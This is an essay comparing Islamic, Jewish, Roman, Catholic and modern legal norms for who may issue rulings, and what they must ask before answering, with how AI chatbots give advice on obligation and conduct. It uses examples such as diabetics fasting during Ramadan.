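# What professional norms for issuing rulings imply for AI that gives normative advice

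## What is a ruling, and how does it differ from information or a court judgment?

A ruling is an authoritative answer about what a person must, may or must not do, given by someone whom a community recognises as competent to answer. Religious and legal traditions have produced rulings, and rules for the people who issue them, for more than two thousand years. Most rulings are not court judgments, because they involve no lawsuit, no officer enforces them, and the questioner decides whether to follow them. Normative advice is a wider term for any answer about obligation or conduct, whether or not it has authority. AI chatbots now give normative advice on matters that people used to take to a mufti, a rabbi, a priest or a lawyer. How far the older rules should apply to chatbots depends first on what sort of answer they give.

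### Four answers to one question

During the month of Ramadan, adult Muslims abstain from food and drink between dawn and sunset. Insulin lowers blood sugar, so someone who injects it and then does not eat can become dangerously ill. People with diabetes therefore ask imams, fatwa websites and chatbots whether they must fast if they take insulin. Whoever replies can state a general rule, report what some authority holds, apply a rule to the person's case, or order the person to comply.

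General rules are the easiest to find. The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops' leaflet *Lenten Fasting & Abstinence* (2021) excuses people with chronic illnesses such as diabetes from the Lenten fast in a single line. *Islamic Ruling on the Fasting of those with Diabetes* (2026), on Jordan's official fatwa website, aliftaa.jo, attaches conditions. A sick person who cannot fast at all is exempt and feeds a needy person instead, while someone who can manage some days fasts on those and makes up the others after Ramadan. Readers still have to work out which description fits them.

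Reporting a position means only stating what a named authority or school of law holds. For example, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Diabetes and Fasting* (2009) records that a council of Muslim jurists and scholars sorted diabetic patients by medical risk, barred those at high risk from fasting and told those at lower risk that they must fast. Someone can report this without agreeing with it or knowing anything about the listener, and the listener can check the report against the text.

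Applying a rule to a person requires facts about that person. In *Fasting and Diabetes*, the Canadian scholar Ahmad Kutty declines to give one ruling for all diabetics because each is different. But when asked about injecting insulin during the fast, Kutty (2022) replied that a person who needs to inject it is exempt and should not fast. The two statements are compatible, since many diabetics do not need insulin. Even the second settles a particular person's case only once someone has established that this person needs to inject insulin.

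Readers can also easily apply the right rule to the wrong question. A diabetic asked Egypt's state fatwa office, Dar Al-Ifta, whether insulin injections would break the fast. Its answer, *Taking insulin injections during the fasting hours of Ramadan*, was that they would not and that the fast is valid. The Fiqh Academy had reached the same result for insulin in *Invalidators of Fasting in Medical Treatments* (1997), though it made an exception for nutritional fluids, which the Egyptian office did not. The Egyptian answer does not give permission to fast, though a hurried reader could take it that way. Under the Fiqh Academy's 2009 resolution, a high-risk patient who fasts anyway commits a sin, even though the fast is valid.

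Only courts and other officials can order someone to comply. A judge who hears a diabetic prisoner's complaint can order the prison to serve meals at different hours, and a prison governor who ignores the order faces a penalty. A mufti can tell a diabetic to eat rather than fast, but cannot compel them to do so.

### Who answers, and whom the answer binds

A mufti is a jurist who answers questions about Islamic law, and a fatwa is the non-binding opinion he gives. Skovgaard-Petersen (2015), in *A Typology of Fatwas*, distinguishes private fatwas, which the mufti can fit to one person's situation and character, from public ones, which he words for anyone who may read them. The anthropologist Hussein Agrama witnessed a mufti recommend masturbation to a man as a lesser evil than an affair with a married woman. The same advice would have meant something quite different if a newspaper had printed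 it as a point of doctrine.

The classic explanation of why a fatwa does not bind comes from al-Nawawi, a 13th-century Syrian jurist of the Shafi'i school of Islamic law. His chapter *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā*, which draws heavily on the slightly older scholar Ibn al-Salah, compares the mufti to a narrator, who passes on a report, rather than to a witness, who helps decide a case between particular people. The mufti tells the questioner what the revealed law holds, and neither kinship nor enmity should influence him. His fatwa therefore carries no obligation of its own, whereas a judge's verdict does. If the diabetic has a duty to eat, the duty comes from the law, and the mufti has only told him about it.

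The same chapter allows wide exceptions to this principle. The earlier jurist al-Sam'ani thought that an answer did not bind a questioner until he committed himself to it, and preferred the view that the obligation began once he felt the answer was sound. Ibn al-Salah made the obligation depend on who else was available. If there was only one mufti, the questioner had to follow him, persuaded or not. If there was another, he had to follow the first if that man was clearly more learned and trustworthy, and otherwise he could ask elsewhere. A villager with only one mufti within reach therefore had no practical alternative to an opinion that was non-binding in theory.

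The same person sometimes served as both mufti and judge. Al-Nawawi's school generally allowed judges to give fatwas, though the early judge Shurayh declined to, saying, "I judge and I do not give fatwā." Skovgaard-Petersen describes judges who consulted muftis on hard points and litigants who obtained fatwas to strengthen their case in court. Saudi courts still accept fatwas from the country's Board of Senior Ulama. People also confuse fatwas with verdicts. Ayatollah Khomeini's call for the murder of the novelist Salman Rushdie was titled *hukm*, the word for a verdict, but nearly everyone calls it a fatwa.

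A posek is a rabbi who decides questions of halakha, Jewish law, and his decision is a psak. A responsum is a written answer to a question of law. The Hebrew name for responsa, *She'elot u-Teshubot*, means "questions and answers". The *Jewish Encyclopedia* article of that title explains the name using the Latin term for the opinions of Roman jurists. According to My Jewish Learning, codes of Jewish law survey whole fields, while a responsum answers a specific question from a person or a community.

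Rabbis disagree about whether a psak binds the questioner. Jacob Lauterbach, who answered the question for the Central Conference of American Rabbis (CCAR), the Reform movement's rabbinical body, thought it did so ethically and only to a degree, because someone with no confidence in the rabbi should not have asked. Legally, according to the CCAR's *Validity of Rabbinical Opinions* (1932), a first opinion binds nobody if other authorities disagree because they read the law differently. The medieval Spanish commentator Ritva went much further. According to The Jewish Press' *Don't Tread On Me* (2025), he held that a sage who declares an item forbidden makes it forbidden by saying so, and that even the sage cannot retract the declaration unless it plainly contradicts the oldest sources. Al-Nawawi's narrator has no such power, since misreporting a rule does not change it.

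In Rome, a jurist's answer could bind the judge in a case, even though the client who had asked for it was free to ignore it. The 2nd-century jurist Gaius, in *Excerpt from Gaius' Institutes of Roman Law*, counts the answers of authorised jurists among the sources of law. If the jurists were unanimous, their opinion had the force of law. If they disagreed, the judge could follow whichever opinion he chose, as the emperor Hadrian had laid down.

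A Catholic confessor hears a penitent's sins and grants or withholds absolution. In IntraText's edition of the *Code of Canon Law*, he must remember that he is "equally a judge and a physician". He must keep to the Church's doctrine, whatever his own opinions. Under canon 981, in IntraText's other translation, he also imposes penances in proportion to the sins. The penitent must perform them, but they bind no one else. His moral advice in the same conversation obliges the penitent only as far as the Church's teaching already did.

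A modern lawyer's advice binds nobody. The client may ignore it, and a court will decide the point for itself. A lawyer who advises carelessly may, however, have to pay for the damage. A judge's decision binds the parties whether or not they find the reasoning convincing. They can appeal, but if they lose and still don't comply, the state will enforce the decision. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, the decisions of higher courts also bind lower courts in later cases, so a judgment works partly like a general rule.

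### Practical and theoretical questions

Jewish law also distinguishes deciding a case from discussing the law. In *Bava Batra 130b*, a page of the Talmud in the online library Sefaria, Rabbi Asi asks his teacher Rabbi Yohanan whether the students should act when he tells them that something is the halakha (law). Rabbi Yohanan tells them not to, unless he adds that it is halakha for practice. According to an older teaching on the same page, a student also may not derive the law from watching a sage decide a case, presumably because an onlooker does not know every fact that mattered to the decision.

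One rabbinic rule limits even a practical ruling to its own circumstances and forbids the person who receives it from extending it to other cases by comparison. The rabbis saw that this rule was too broad, since most of Jewish law works by comparing cases. Rav Ashi therefore applied the ban only to animals with fatal injuries, where similar injuries can have different outcomes. For example, a cut on one side of an organ kills the animal, while a cut on the other side does not.

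The Shulchan Arukh, the standard 16th-century code, applies the distinction to what a student may do in his teacher's lifetime. Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence and The Future of The Rabbinate*, a collection of texts for study, reproduces the passages. Only a decision on an actual case brought before the person deciding it counts as a ruling. If people ask a student which of two authorities the law follows, he may say what he thinks. He may also repeat a rule that everybody knows, such as the one permitting a mixture in which the permitted food outweighs the forbidden food sixty to one. According to one opinion, he may also quote what earlier authorities decided, as long as he does not use his own reasoning to extend their decisions to different cases.

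On this account, the danger lies in applying the answer for one case to another, and al-Nawawi treats that step in much the same way. A man who has merely memorised a law book may, if no mufti is within reach, read out its answer to the identical question. He may not extend that answer to a similar case, even if he sees no difference. Someone who is not qualified to derive rules and has only an unreliable copy of a book should say that he found the point in a copy of so-and-so's work, and not phrase it as a fatwa. In both traditions, the wording was meant to show the listener which kind of answer he was getting.

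The distinction is less clear in practice. *Artificial Intelligence can Imitate Rabbinic Rulings*, an article from the Israeli rabbinical organisation Tzohar, uses psak to mean both the general law in the codes and the guidance in responsa that applies this law to a particular situation. It adds that the codes also contain much guidance on particular situations, and the responsa much general law.

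### Why anyone regulated advice that does not bind

An opinion that binds nobody still needs rules, because questioners act on what they hear. Al-Nawawi assumes this throughout. He says a mufti should not reply only that the scholars differ, because the questioner wants something he can act on. The mufti should give a definite answer or hold back until he has one. When a layperson asks about something that has not happened, the mufti has no duty to reply.

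The questioner is also badly placed to catch a mistake. Al-Nawawi defines him as someone who accepts another person's position without proof, and a person who could assess the proof would hardly need to ask. In court, an opposing party has every reason to attack a bad argument, and an appeal may follow. A fatwa or a psak often involves only two people, and only the one giving it knows the law, so that person has to guard against mistakes. The questioner then marries, divides an estate or stops eating based on the answer.

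### How a language model answers

A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, contains billions of numbers that are adjusted during training on a vast body of text. Further training makes it more likely to produce replies that people or automated checks rate highly. Given a conversation, the model calculates which word fragments are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Many chatbots also search for documents and add them to the conversation before answering.

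A model uses the same process to produce every kind of answer that needs no power of enforcement. Suppose a 58-year-old woman who injects insulin and lives alone asks whether to fast. The model may produce a general rule about illness, a report of the Fiqh Academy's position, or the sentence "you should not fast". Nothing in how it works requires it to label which kind of answer it has produced, as Rabbi Yohanan did for his students, or to stop before applying what the books say to her case.

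The personal details in her question do much to blur the line between information and a ruling. If she had asked what Islamic law provides for diabetics, she would have received information. Once she has given her age, her medicine and her living arrangements, even a bare general rule reads as a reply to those facts, and she will probably apply it to herself even if the model has not. Online fatwa archives already carried some of this risk, because a reader could take an answer to a stranger's question as an answer to her own. But an archive shows every visitor the same page, and she can see that it was written for somebody else, whereas the chatbot is replying to her, whether or not it has taken account of the facts that a mufti would have asked about.

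## Who was allowed to issue rulings, and how was fitness tested?

Someone who cannot judge a ruling can still ask about the person who issued it. Religious and legal traditions therefore made rules about who could issue rulings, though they disagreed about what to test and who should do the testing. Al-Nawawi's rules for muftis are among the most detailed.

### The mufti's character and learning

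*The Etiquettes of a Fatwā* requires a mufti to be a Muslim adult of sound mind, trustworthy, free of serious wrongdoing and respectable in his habits. He must think calmly, reason well and stay alert. He must be a "jurist of the self", which means roughly that legal thinking comes naturally to him. The list has no condition about free birth, public office or certificates.

Jurists agreed that a known wrongdoer could not give fatwas, however much law he knew. They were less sure about a man who seemed upright but whose private life nobody had examined. Al-Nawawi preferred to accept his fatwas, since ordinary people, unlike judges, had no good way to investigate him. In practice, then, people judged a scholar's character mostly by his reputation. Malik, the 8th-century founder of the Maliki school, set himself a higher standard. He thought a scholar should require more of himself than of others,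 so that he could drop the extra without sinning.

Al-Nawawi's account of the learning required starts with the independent mufti, who derives rules directly from the Qur'an, the Prophet's example, the consensus of scholars and analogy. He needs to know the hadith (reports of what the Prophet said and did), which texts had been repealed by later ones, Arabic grammar, and where scholars agreed and disagreed, and to have long practice in using all this. Some theorists saw no reason for him to memorise the detailed law as well, because ijtihad produces the detailed law and so cannot require it. Ibn al-Salah agreed for a scholar reasoning on his own account, but thought that someone who answered the public should have most of the law in his head and be able to find the rest easily.

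The mufti also needed arithmetic to rule on inheritance. Suppose a man leaves a wife, two parents and two daughters. Islamic law assigns the wife one eighth, each parent one sixth and the daughters two thirds between them. In twenty-fourths, these shares add up to 3 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 27, more than the whole estate. Jurists therefore divide the estate into 27 parts instead of 24 but keep each heir's number of parts unchanged, so the wife receives 3/27, or one ninth. A mufti who knew the rule but couldn't do the sum would promise her an eighth. Al-Nawawi tells muftis to write her share as "three shares out of twenty-seven".

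### Four grades within a school

By al-Nawawi's day there had long been no independent muftis. The people who gave fatwas belonged to a school of law, and he sorted them into four grades by how far they could reason for themselves. Muftis of different grades would differ in how they handled a question the classical jurists never faced, such as whether an insulin injection breaks the fast.

The most accomplished muftis of a school used its founder's method but did not take his conclusions on trust. If asked about the injection, a Shafi'i mufti of this rank would go back to the Qur'an and the hadith and read them using al-Shafi'i's method, because he thought it was the best. His fatwa carried the same weight as an independent mufti's, and scholars counted his view when deciding whether there was a consensus. Several of al-Shafi'i's followers claimed this status, but Ibn al-Salah doubted that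 most of them were as free from imitation as they said.

A mufti one grade down treated the rulings of his school's founder much as an independent mufti treated revelation, as material from which to derive new rulings. He might be weak in hadith or Arabic. Asked whether an injection breaks a fast, he would work out an answer from what al-Shafi'i had said about other things that break it. Jurists called this extraction. If the founder had ruled differently on two similar cases, the mufti could apply the ruling from one to the other only if he could find no difference between them. Al-Nawawi remarks that in most such cases there could be a difference. A questioner who acted on an extracted ruling was following al-Shafi'i, not the mufti, yet Ibn al-Salah thought that nobody should attribute the ruling to al-Shafi'i.

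The next rank down comprised the scholars who, up to about the year 1000, edited the school's law and wrote most of its standard books. They knew the law and its proofs, and could defend a position or choose between two. But they had memorised less than their predecessors, or had less practice in deriving rules. They still used analogy in their fatwas, even where it was not obvious.

A mufti of the lowest grade knew the school's law well, including its difficult parts, but was weak on the proofs. He could report what the founder and the school's leading jurists had written. He could also answer a new case if he could see without much thought that it was the same as a written one, or if it plainly fell under one of the school's rules. Otherwise he had to decline, and he should probably have declined the question about insulin. The 11th-century jurist al-Juwayni expected such gaps to be rare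 because the school's books covered nearly everything, but that looks optimistic for medical questions.

Even a mufti who only reported his school's views had to read widely to know what they were. One or two books were not enough. Al-Nawawi warns that ten works may agree on a point and still depart from the view the school prefers.

All these grades required a jurist to have memorized the school's law and to have an aptitude for legal thinking. An expert in legal theory, the study of how to derive rules from sources, still had to ask a mufti about his own affairs if he had not learned the law itself. *Irsyad Usul al-Fiqh Series 24*, from the Mufti of Federal Territory's Office in Malaysia, repeats this rule for present-day readers and also applies it to experts in Arabic.

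### One subject, or one book

Al-Nawawi, following al-Ghazali, allowed a man to be a mufti in any single subject he had mastered, such as inheritance or the rites of the pilgrimage to Mecca. Some jurists rejected the idea altogether. Ibn al-Sabbagh accepted it only for inheritance, perhaps because inheritance law uses fixed shares and a set list of relatives and so depends little on the rest of the law.

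Orthodox Judaism has a modern counterpart in the *yoetzet halacha*, a woman trained to answer other women's questions about the laws of menstruation and marital relations. Many women prefer not to ask a man these questions. The yoetzet explains the law and applies settled rules under a rabbi's supervision, and refers new or complicated cases to him.

Al-Nawawi's grades exclude the man who has only memorised a book or two. He may read out an answer but not extend it to a similar case, and the questioner must first try to reach a real mufti, even one in another town. A layman who acts on what the memoriser reads out is following the founder of the school, since the memoriser only conveys the text. Ibn al-Salah forbade the memoriser to use analogy because he could be mistaken. Someone who knows the text but not the principles behind it cannot tell which differences between cases matter, so his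 certainty that two cases are alike is poor evidence that they are.

Jurists had three views about whether a layman who knew one rule and its proof could give a fatwa on it. Some allowed it, since on that point he knew what a scholar knew. Others allowed it only if the proof came from the Qur'an or the Prophet's example. Al-Nawawi preferred the third view, which was to forbid it. He doesn't give a reason here, but the layman would hardly know whether another rule changed the answer.

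### Who did the testing

Students did not have to pass an examination before issuing their first fatwa. Malik said that he did not begin until seventy people had testified to his fitness. In the Malaysian office's account, he names two of those he asked, his teachers Rabi'a and Yahya ibn Sa'id, and adds that he would have stopped if they had told him to. He concluded that nobody should judge himself qualified before asking people who know more. The test depended on the witnesses' learning, since laymen could have testified only to his popularity.

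Al-Khatib al-Baghdadi, an 11th-century scholar whom al-Nawawi quotes, also wanted the ruler to review the muftis, confirm the fit and bar the unfit, threatening to punish any who resumed. The ruler was to ask the scholars of the day and rely on those he could trust, rather than judge the muftis' learning himself. Modern professional licensing works in much the same way, combining state enforcement with assessment by peers.

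Where no ruler tested muftis' fitness, the questioner had to make his own enquiries. A teaching post did not prove that its holder could give fatwas. Al-Nawawi accepted a general reputation for being qualified, though one jurist objected that popular fame might rest on fraud. Many thought the word of one upright person was enough. Ibn al-Salah wanted that person to know enough law to tell a real scholar from an impostor, because impostors so often deceived laypeople. But the questioner then had to judge whether the informant was competent.

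Muftis also policed each other. People often took the same written question to several muftis, and each added his answer to the sheet. A mufti who saw an answer from someone unqualified was supposed to refuse to write beside it, so as not to lend it support, and could strike it out and scold the questioner for consulting that person. But if the unqualified man had become so powerful that refusing to answer alongside him would leave people with only his fatwas, the qualified mufti was supposed to write his own answer on the same sheet, as the lesser of two evils.

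### A teacher's permission

Jewish tradition traces ordination, *semikhah*, back to Moses, who passed his authority to Joshua. That chain ended in the 4th or 5th century. Rabbis now receive a more modest ordination under the same name. Moses Isserles, a 16th-century Polish authority cited in the notes to Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Torah Study*, equated this modern form with a teacher's permission to rule.

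The Talmud traces the need for such permission to a misheard word. In Hadran's *Sanhedrin 5*, Judah the Patriarch, the leader of the Jews of Roman Palestine around the year 200, came to a town where people were kneading dough while ritually impure. They thought the dough was safe because they had mixed it with swamp water, which they understood a visiting scholar to have said does not make food susceptible to impurity. The scholar had actually said *mei beitzim*, Hebrew for "water of eggs", meaning egg white, but the townspeople heard *mei betza'im*, water from swamps. The sages then decreed that no scholar could teach the law without his teacher's permission. The scholar apparently knew the law well but failed to make himself clear, a problem that a written test of his knowledge would not have revealed but a teacher who had heard him speak might have noticed.

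A teacher could limit permission to issue rulings to certain subjects or a period of time, and could withhold it from someone who was thoroughly competent. When two nephews of Rabbi Hiyya were leaving for Babylonia, he asked Judah to authorise them. One nephew, Rabba bar Hana, received permission to rule on what is forbidden and permitted, to judge money cases and to release firstborn animals for eating, which is lawful only if the animal has a permanent blemish. The other, Rav, received the first two permissions but not the last, though he had spent eighteen months with a shepherd learning to tell permanent blemishes from temporary ones.

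The Talmud offers two explanations. Judah may have wanted to leave some business for Rabba bar Hana, so that the Babylonians would respect him. Or Rav may have been so expert that he would have approved blemishes ordinary people could not tell apart from temporary ones, and they would have copied his decisions wrongly. On the second explanation, fitness to rule depended partly on how bystanders would interpret the ruling.

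The rabbis blamed both students who ruled before they were ready and those who were ready but did not rule. A verse in Proverbs speaks of a woman who has "cast down many wounded" and of the mighty whom she has slain. In the Talmudic passage in Fuchsberg Center's *Avodah Zarah, Daf Yod Tet, Part 4*, Rav applies the first phrase to the unready student and the second to the ready one. Maimonides, the 12th-century codifier, called the unready student wicked, foolish and arrogant, and suspected him of wanting to impress common people. He wrote that a ready scholar who keeps silent puts stumbling blocks before the blind. According to Sefaria's notes, Maimonides elsewhere confined this blame to times when people need the scholar, and praised him for holding back if someone else was fit to answer.

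The same Talmudic passage sets the age of readiness at forty. Maimonides left the number out, and commentators have suggested various reasons, including that he cared only about ability. In the 16th century, Joseph Karo, who wrote the Shulchan Arukh, and a colleague known as the Mabit disagreed over the age limit. The Jewish Press reports that the practical objection to the limit was that students who could not issue rulings could not lead communities. It also reports that Karo wrote to leading rabbis in Egypt, Jerusalem and Salonica for support. According to The Jewish Press (2023), most authorities now set the minimum at eighteen instead of forty, on the assumption that younger people lack the maturity for a position of authority.

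### Control, and knowing whose ruling it was

Some of these restrictions had little to do with whether the answer would be right. Under Maimonides' rules, a student could not set himself up as an authority during his teacher's lifetime without permission, even if they lived at opposite ends of the world. This rule was meant to protect the teacher's honour. It did not apply when following it would harm other people too much, so a student who saw someone about to break the law could warn him at once, even in front of the teacher.

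Political authority mattered too. The exilarch, the head of the Jews in Babylonia, could give judges a permission that spared them from paying for their mistakes. According to the Talmud, his permission was also valid in the Land of Israel, while the patriarch's was not valid in Babylonia, because only the exilarch had government power behind him. An expert who judged without any permission still gave a valid judgment. The exilarch's permission affected the expert's liability but was not further evidence of his learning.

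Before Augustus, anyone in Rome who had confidence in his own learning answered legal questions, according to the 2nd-century jurist Pomponius. His account is in the *Digest*, the 6th-century collection of Roman legal writing (hosted in English by Université Grenoble Alpes). Augustus decreed that jurists might answer in his name, to give the law greater authority, and jurists began to seek this as a privilege. Modern historians call it the *ius respondendi*, the right to give opinions. Pomponius does not mention an examination. Wealth was evidently not a condition, since Sabinus, who received the right from Tiberius, lived mostly on what his pupils gave him and was about fifty when he rose to equestrian rank.

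When some former praetors (senior magistrates) asked the emperor Hadrian for the right, he replied that it was not something to ask for, and that anyone who trusted his own knowledge should prepare himself to advise the people. Pomponius' few lines make it hard to tell whether Hadrian was reopening the profession or politely turning them down. On either reading, the grant depended at least as much on the emperor's authority as on the jurist's learning.

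*Constructing Legal Reasoning* (Sofuoğlu and Iskandar, 2025) describes how the Ottoman Empire created the office of Shaykh al-Islam in the 15th century. Its holder issued fatwas on the sultan's behalf, and his staff standardised the wording. These fatwas covered war and legislation as well as private life. Central control probably made answers more consistent, and it also gave the sultan a say in who commented on his policies.

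Permission to rule is of little use if nobody can tell who gave the ruling. Pomponius says that before Augustus, jurists did not seal their answers, and often wrote to the judge directly or relied on the client's word, which suggests that sealed answers became normal afterwards. Al-Nawawi wanted a mufti to end a written fatwa with his name, his town or tribe, and his school. Some jurists advised muftis to keep the same pen and handwriting, to make forgery harder. A mufti also had to fill any blank space on the sheet so that the questioner could not add words after he had answered, as someone once did to the judge Abu Hamid al-Marwarrudhi. These precautions help people trace a bad answer to its author and protect jurists from blame for answers they did not write, though they do not make an answer correct.

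### An assembly of ten

One tradition did not expect a single person to have all the necessary knowledge. The twelfth book of the *Manusmriti* (Laws of Manu), an ancient Indian legal text, requires an assembly of learned Brahmins, members of the priestly class, to settle points that the sacred law does not mention. Nobody may dispute the result. Its members must have studied the Veda, the oldest Hindu scriptures, with its supporting disciplines, and be able to give proofs from the revealed texts.

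A full assembly in the *Manusmriti* has at least ten members. Three of them each know one of the three principal Vedas. The others are a logician, a specialist in interpreting Vedic texts, an expert in the meanings of Vedic words, a reciter of the sacred law, and three men from the first three stages of life (student, householder and forest hermit). Wisdom Library's *Manusmriti with the Commentary of Medhatithi* quotes a ten-member variant from the lawgiver Baudhayana, with four experts for four Vedas and no logician. A smaller assembly of three Vedic scholars may also decide.

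One Brahmin who knew the Veda outweighed any number of ignorant men, and even thousands of Brahmins who lived off the name of their caste could not form an assembly. Members had to be both Brahmin by birth and learned, so the system excluded most people for reasons unrelated to what they knew.

### Lawyers' licences and their critics

Modern bar admission combines several of these tests. Most American states require applicants to hold a degree from an accredited law school, pass an examination and undergo a character inquiry, which covers matters such as criminal convictions and honesty on the application form. Successful applicants go on a public register, and the state's highest court can remove them. People who give others legal advice without a licence risk prosecution for the unauthorized practice of law, and states now have to decide whether that prohibition applies to chatbots.

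Courts have often drawn the same line as al-Nawawi, who let a man who had memorised one book pass on its text but not apply it. In *Florida Bar v. Brumbaugh* (1978), the Florida Supreme Court considered the case of Marilyn Brumbaugh, a secretary who prepared divorce papers for people without lawyers. The court let her sell blank forms and printed information, and type in what customers had written, but it did not let her tell them which forms they needed or how best to fill them in.

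The American Bar Association defends such limits as protection for the public against unqualified advisers. The argument has some force, because a client usually can't recognise bad advice and a missed deadline may be impossible to repair. In much of Latin America, a *notario* is a highly trained lawyer. Some notaries public in the United States, who need no legal training, have used the title to sell immigration advice. Their clients have filed hopeless applications and ended up facing deportation.

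Critics reply that licensing mainly protects lawyers' incomes and leaves the poor without advice. In *Policing the Professional Monopoly* (1981), the legal scholar Deborah Rhode surveyed how American bar authorities enforced the ban on unlicensed practice. Only about 2 percent of the matters they dealt with came from customers and involved a specific injury. This is evidence against the view that harm to clients drives enforcement. It does not prove that harm was rare, because a client may never find out that the advice was bad, and an immigrant without papers has good reason not to complain.

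The lack of advice is easier to document. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, reported in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans received no help or not enough for 92 percent of their substantial civil legal problems. Licensing is only one cause, alongside thin public funding and complex courts, but it does stop some people from giving free help. The non-profit Upsolve wanted to train volunteers, including a pastor in the Bronx, to give free advice to people facing debt-collection suits, using a one-page court form. In 2022 a federal judge barred New York from prosecuting them. An appeals court set that order aside in 2025, holding that the judge had applied too strict a test to the state's law.

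In England and Wales, Parliament reserves certain legal work, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people, but in most fields anyone may give legal advice, even for money. *Contesting Professionalism* (Moorhead, Paterson and Sherr, 2003) compared solicitors with non-lawyers in advice agencies, both working under legal aid contracts. The non-lawyers generally did better work, though they took longer and cost more. Specialisation predicted quality better than professional status did. The agencies had to meet the contract's quality standards, so the result is little evidence about advisers who meet no such standards. But it suggests that a general law licence is a poor measure of competence in welfare benefits or debt, and it supports al-Nawawi's view that someone can be fit to answer in one subject only.

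Some American states have licensed non-lawyers to do limited legal work. Washington began licensing legal technicians for family law under a 2012 court rule, but decided in 2020 to stop admitting new ones because the program was expensive and few people had joined. Arizona has licensed legal paraprofessionals in several fields since 2021.

The complaint about incomes applies less well to the older institutions, because several of them restricted both who could answer and what he could earn. Al-Nawawi thought a mufti should preferably work without pay. He could draw a stipend from the public treasury, and the caliph Umar is said to have paid such men a hundred dinars a year, but a mufti with a stipend could not normally charge a fee as well. One jurist got round the limits by arguing that the mufti owed the questioner a spoken answer, so he could charge for writing it down. A town's only mufti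 had to answer, and al-Nawawi thought the correct view was that he could not even take the stipend. American lawyers have no comparable duty. The American Bar Association asks them to aim for fifty hours of unpaid work a year, but they do not lose their licences if they do none.

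## What did a jurist have to find out before answering, and when was the right answer none?

A mufti could know the law perfectly and still give the wrong answer if he misunderstood the question or the person asking it. Al-Nawawi's chapter therefore has rules about what a mufti must find out before answering and when he should not answer.

### What the questioner's words meant

*The Etiquettes of a Fatwā* forbids a mufti to rule on oaths, acknowledgements of what one person owes another, and other matters that depend on wording, unless he comes from the speaker's town or knows its usage as well as a local does. If a man swears not to eat meat and then eats fish, whether he has broken his oath depends on what people around him mean by "meat". The Qur'an uses "tender meat" for food that people take from the sea, but few people who ask a butcher for meat expect fish. A mufti who had learned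 the word only from books might wrongly tell the man to atone for breaking his oath.

Money raised the same problem. Shabana (2019), in *Custom and Modern Constructions of Sharīʿa*, explains that jurists separated customs of wording from customs of practice, such as the usual terms of a lease. "Dirham" could refer to any currency of that name, but people in a given region took it to mean the common one there, so a man who admitted owing a hundred dirhams owed a hundred of those. A custom counted only if it was widespread and regular, already existed when the parties made their agreement, and did not conflict with the agreement's explicit terms. The mufti therefore needed to know what people meant by a word when the agreement was made, which might be years before anyone asked him.

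Al-Nawawi told muftis to ask about any ambiguous word, including how to pronounce it. Arabic writing normally leaves out short vowels, so readers can take the same letters for different words. Muftis also had to read the end of a written question with special care, since the whole question might depend on one word there. One scholar advised reading easy questions as slowly as hard ones, to keep up the habit.

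Spoken questions could be just as unclear. *The Stumbling of Fatwa and Its Impact On Islamic Societies* (Bensala, 2023) repeats two examples from the medieval jurist Ibn Aqil. If someone asks whether he may eat after dawn in Ramadan, the mufti must ask which dawn he means, because Islamic law distinguishes a first, false dawn from the true one, when the fast begins. If someone asks whether he may sell a pound of dates for a pound of dates, the mufti should say yes, on the condition that the weights are equal.

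### Asking for details, or answering with an "if"

Al-Nawawi thought it a mistake to give one answer for every case when the answer depended on details. If the questioner was present, the safest course was to ask him for the details, rewrite the question to include them, and answer that. A mufti who already knew which version of the facts was true could answer that version alone, adding "this is how it is if the case is such and such". If the mufti could not find the questioner, he had to set out the possible versions and rule on each.

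The Maliki jurist Abu al-Hasan and others disliked answers that covered every version of the facts because they taught immoral people, presumably by showing them which facts to claim. Suppose a fatwa says that a divorce counts if the husband knew what he was saying, but not if he was delirious with fever. A husband who regrets his words then has a reason to claim he was delirious. If the mufti asks about his health first, the husband does not yet know which reply would help him.

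Al-Nawawi had the same concern about lawsuits. A mufti was not supposed to tell someone in the abstract what would make a certain kind of claim succeed, because somebody else might lose a right as a result. He could ask what the person was claiming, and then say what supported the claim and what did not. He also couldn't write down only the points in the questioner's favour.

A mufti writing a fatwa had to answer the question on the paper, even if he knew more about the affair. If he wanted to address a fact that the question left out, he had to state it as a condition. Anyone who read the sheet later, including a judge, could then see which facts the answer assumed. But the mufti could volunteer related information that the questioner needed. A sailor once asked the Prophet whether he could wash for prayer with seawater. The Prophet said that the water was pure, and added that the dead creatures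 in it were lawful to eat.

Conditions mattered most when someone's life was at stake. If people asked about a man who had called prayer a game, the mufti was to say that if there was clear evidence, the ruler should ask the man to repent. He was not to rush to say that the man must die. If only one of a remark's possible meanings was blasphemous, someone had to ask the speaker which he meant. In a murder case, the mufti had to list all the conditions for retaliation. He had usually heard only one side and seen no evidence, so an unconditional answer would have treated an accusation as a fact.

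A mufti did not have to state every condition. Someone who kills a relative cannot inherit from him, but muftis did not usually say so when they divided an estate, because people already understood it. They did have to say whether a "brother" shared both parents with the dead man or only one, since this changes the shares. So a mufti needed some sense of which assumptions might be false and what a layperson could fill in for himself. Al-Nawawi otherwise wanted short answers. The judge Abu Hamid once answered a question that ended "Is it permissible or not?" with only "No, and with Allah is every success."

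Attention to circumstances could also get a questioner out of trouble. A man told Abu Hanifa, the 8th-century founder of the Hanafi school, that he had sworn to have intercourse with his wife in the daytime during Ramadan without sinning or owing any penance. Intercourse breaks the fast and carries a heavy penance, but travellers do not have to fast, so Abu Hanifa told him to "travel with her."

### The customs of a stranger's land

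Al-Qarafi, a 13th-century Maliki jurist in Egypt, applied this reasoning to custom in general. In a passage translated in *Importance of Context in Religious Fatwas*, he tells muftis not to cling all their lives to what they find in books. If a stranger comes for advice, the mufti should ask about the customs of the stranger's land and answer by those, rather than by the customs of the mufti's own land or those recorded in his books.

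The argument depends on distinguishing a rule from the custom that determines what it requires. Hanafi jurists, for example, set the support that a husband owes his wife by what men of the couple's social class customarily provide. An old law book may record what satisfied this rule in the author's city. A mufti who copies that standard into a fatwa for a different city misapplies the rule. According to Yaqeen Institute's *A Sober Second Thought*, al-Qarafi called it "contrary to consensus" to keep applying a custom-based ruling after the custom had changed.

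The 14th-century jurist al-Shatibi gave an example of this. Islamic law requires witnesses to be of upright character. Respectable people in the eastern lands disapproved of men who went bareheaded, while those in the Maghreb did not. A bare head therefore counted against a witness in the east but not in the Maghreb. Al-Shatibi concluded that such differences were not differences in the divine law, since the requirement was the same in both places.

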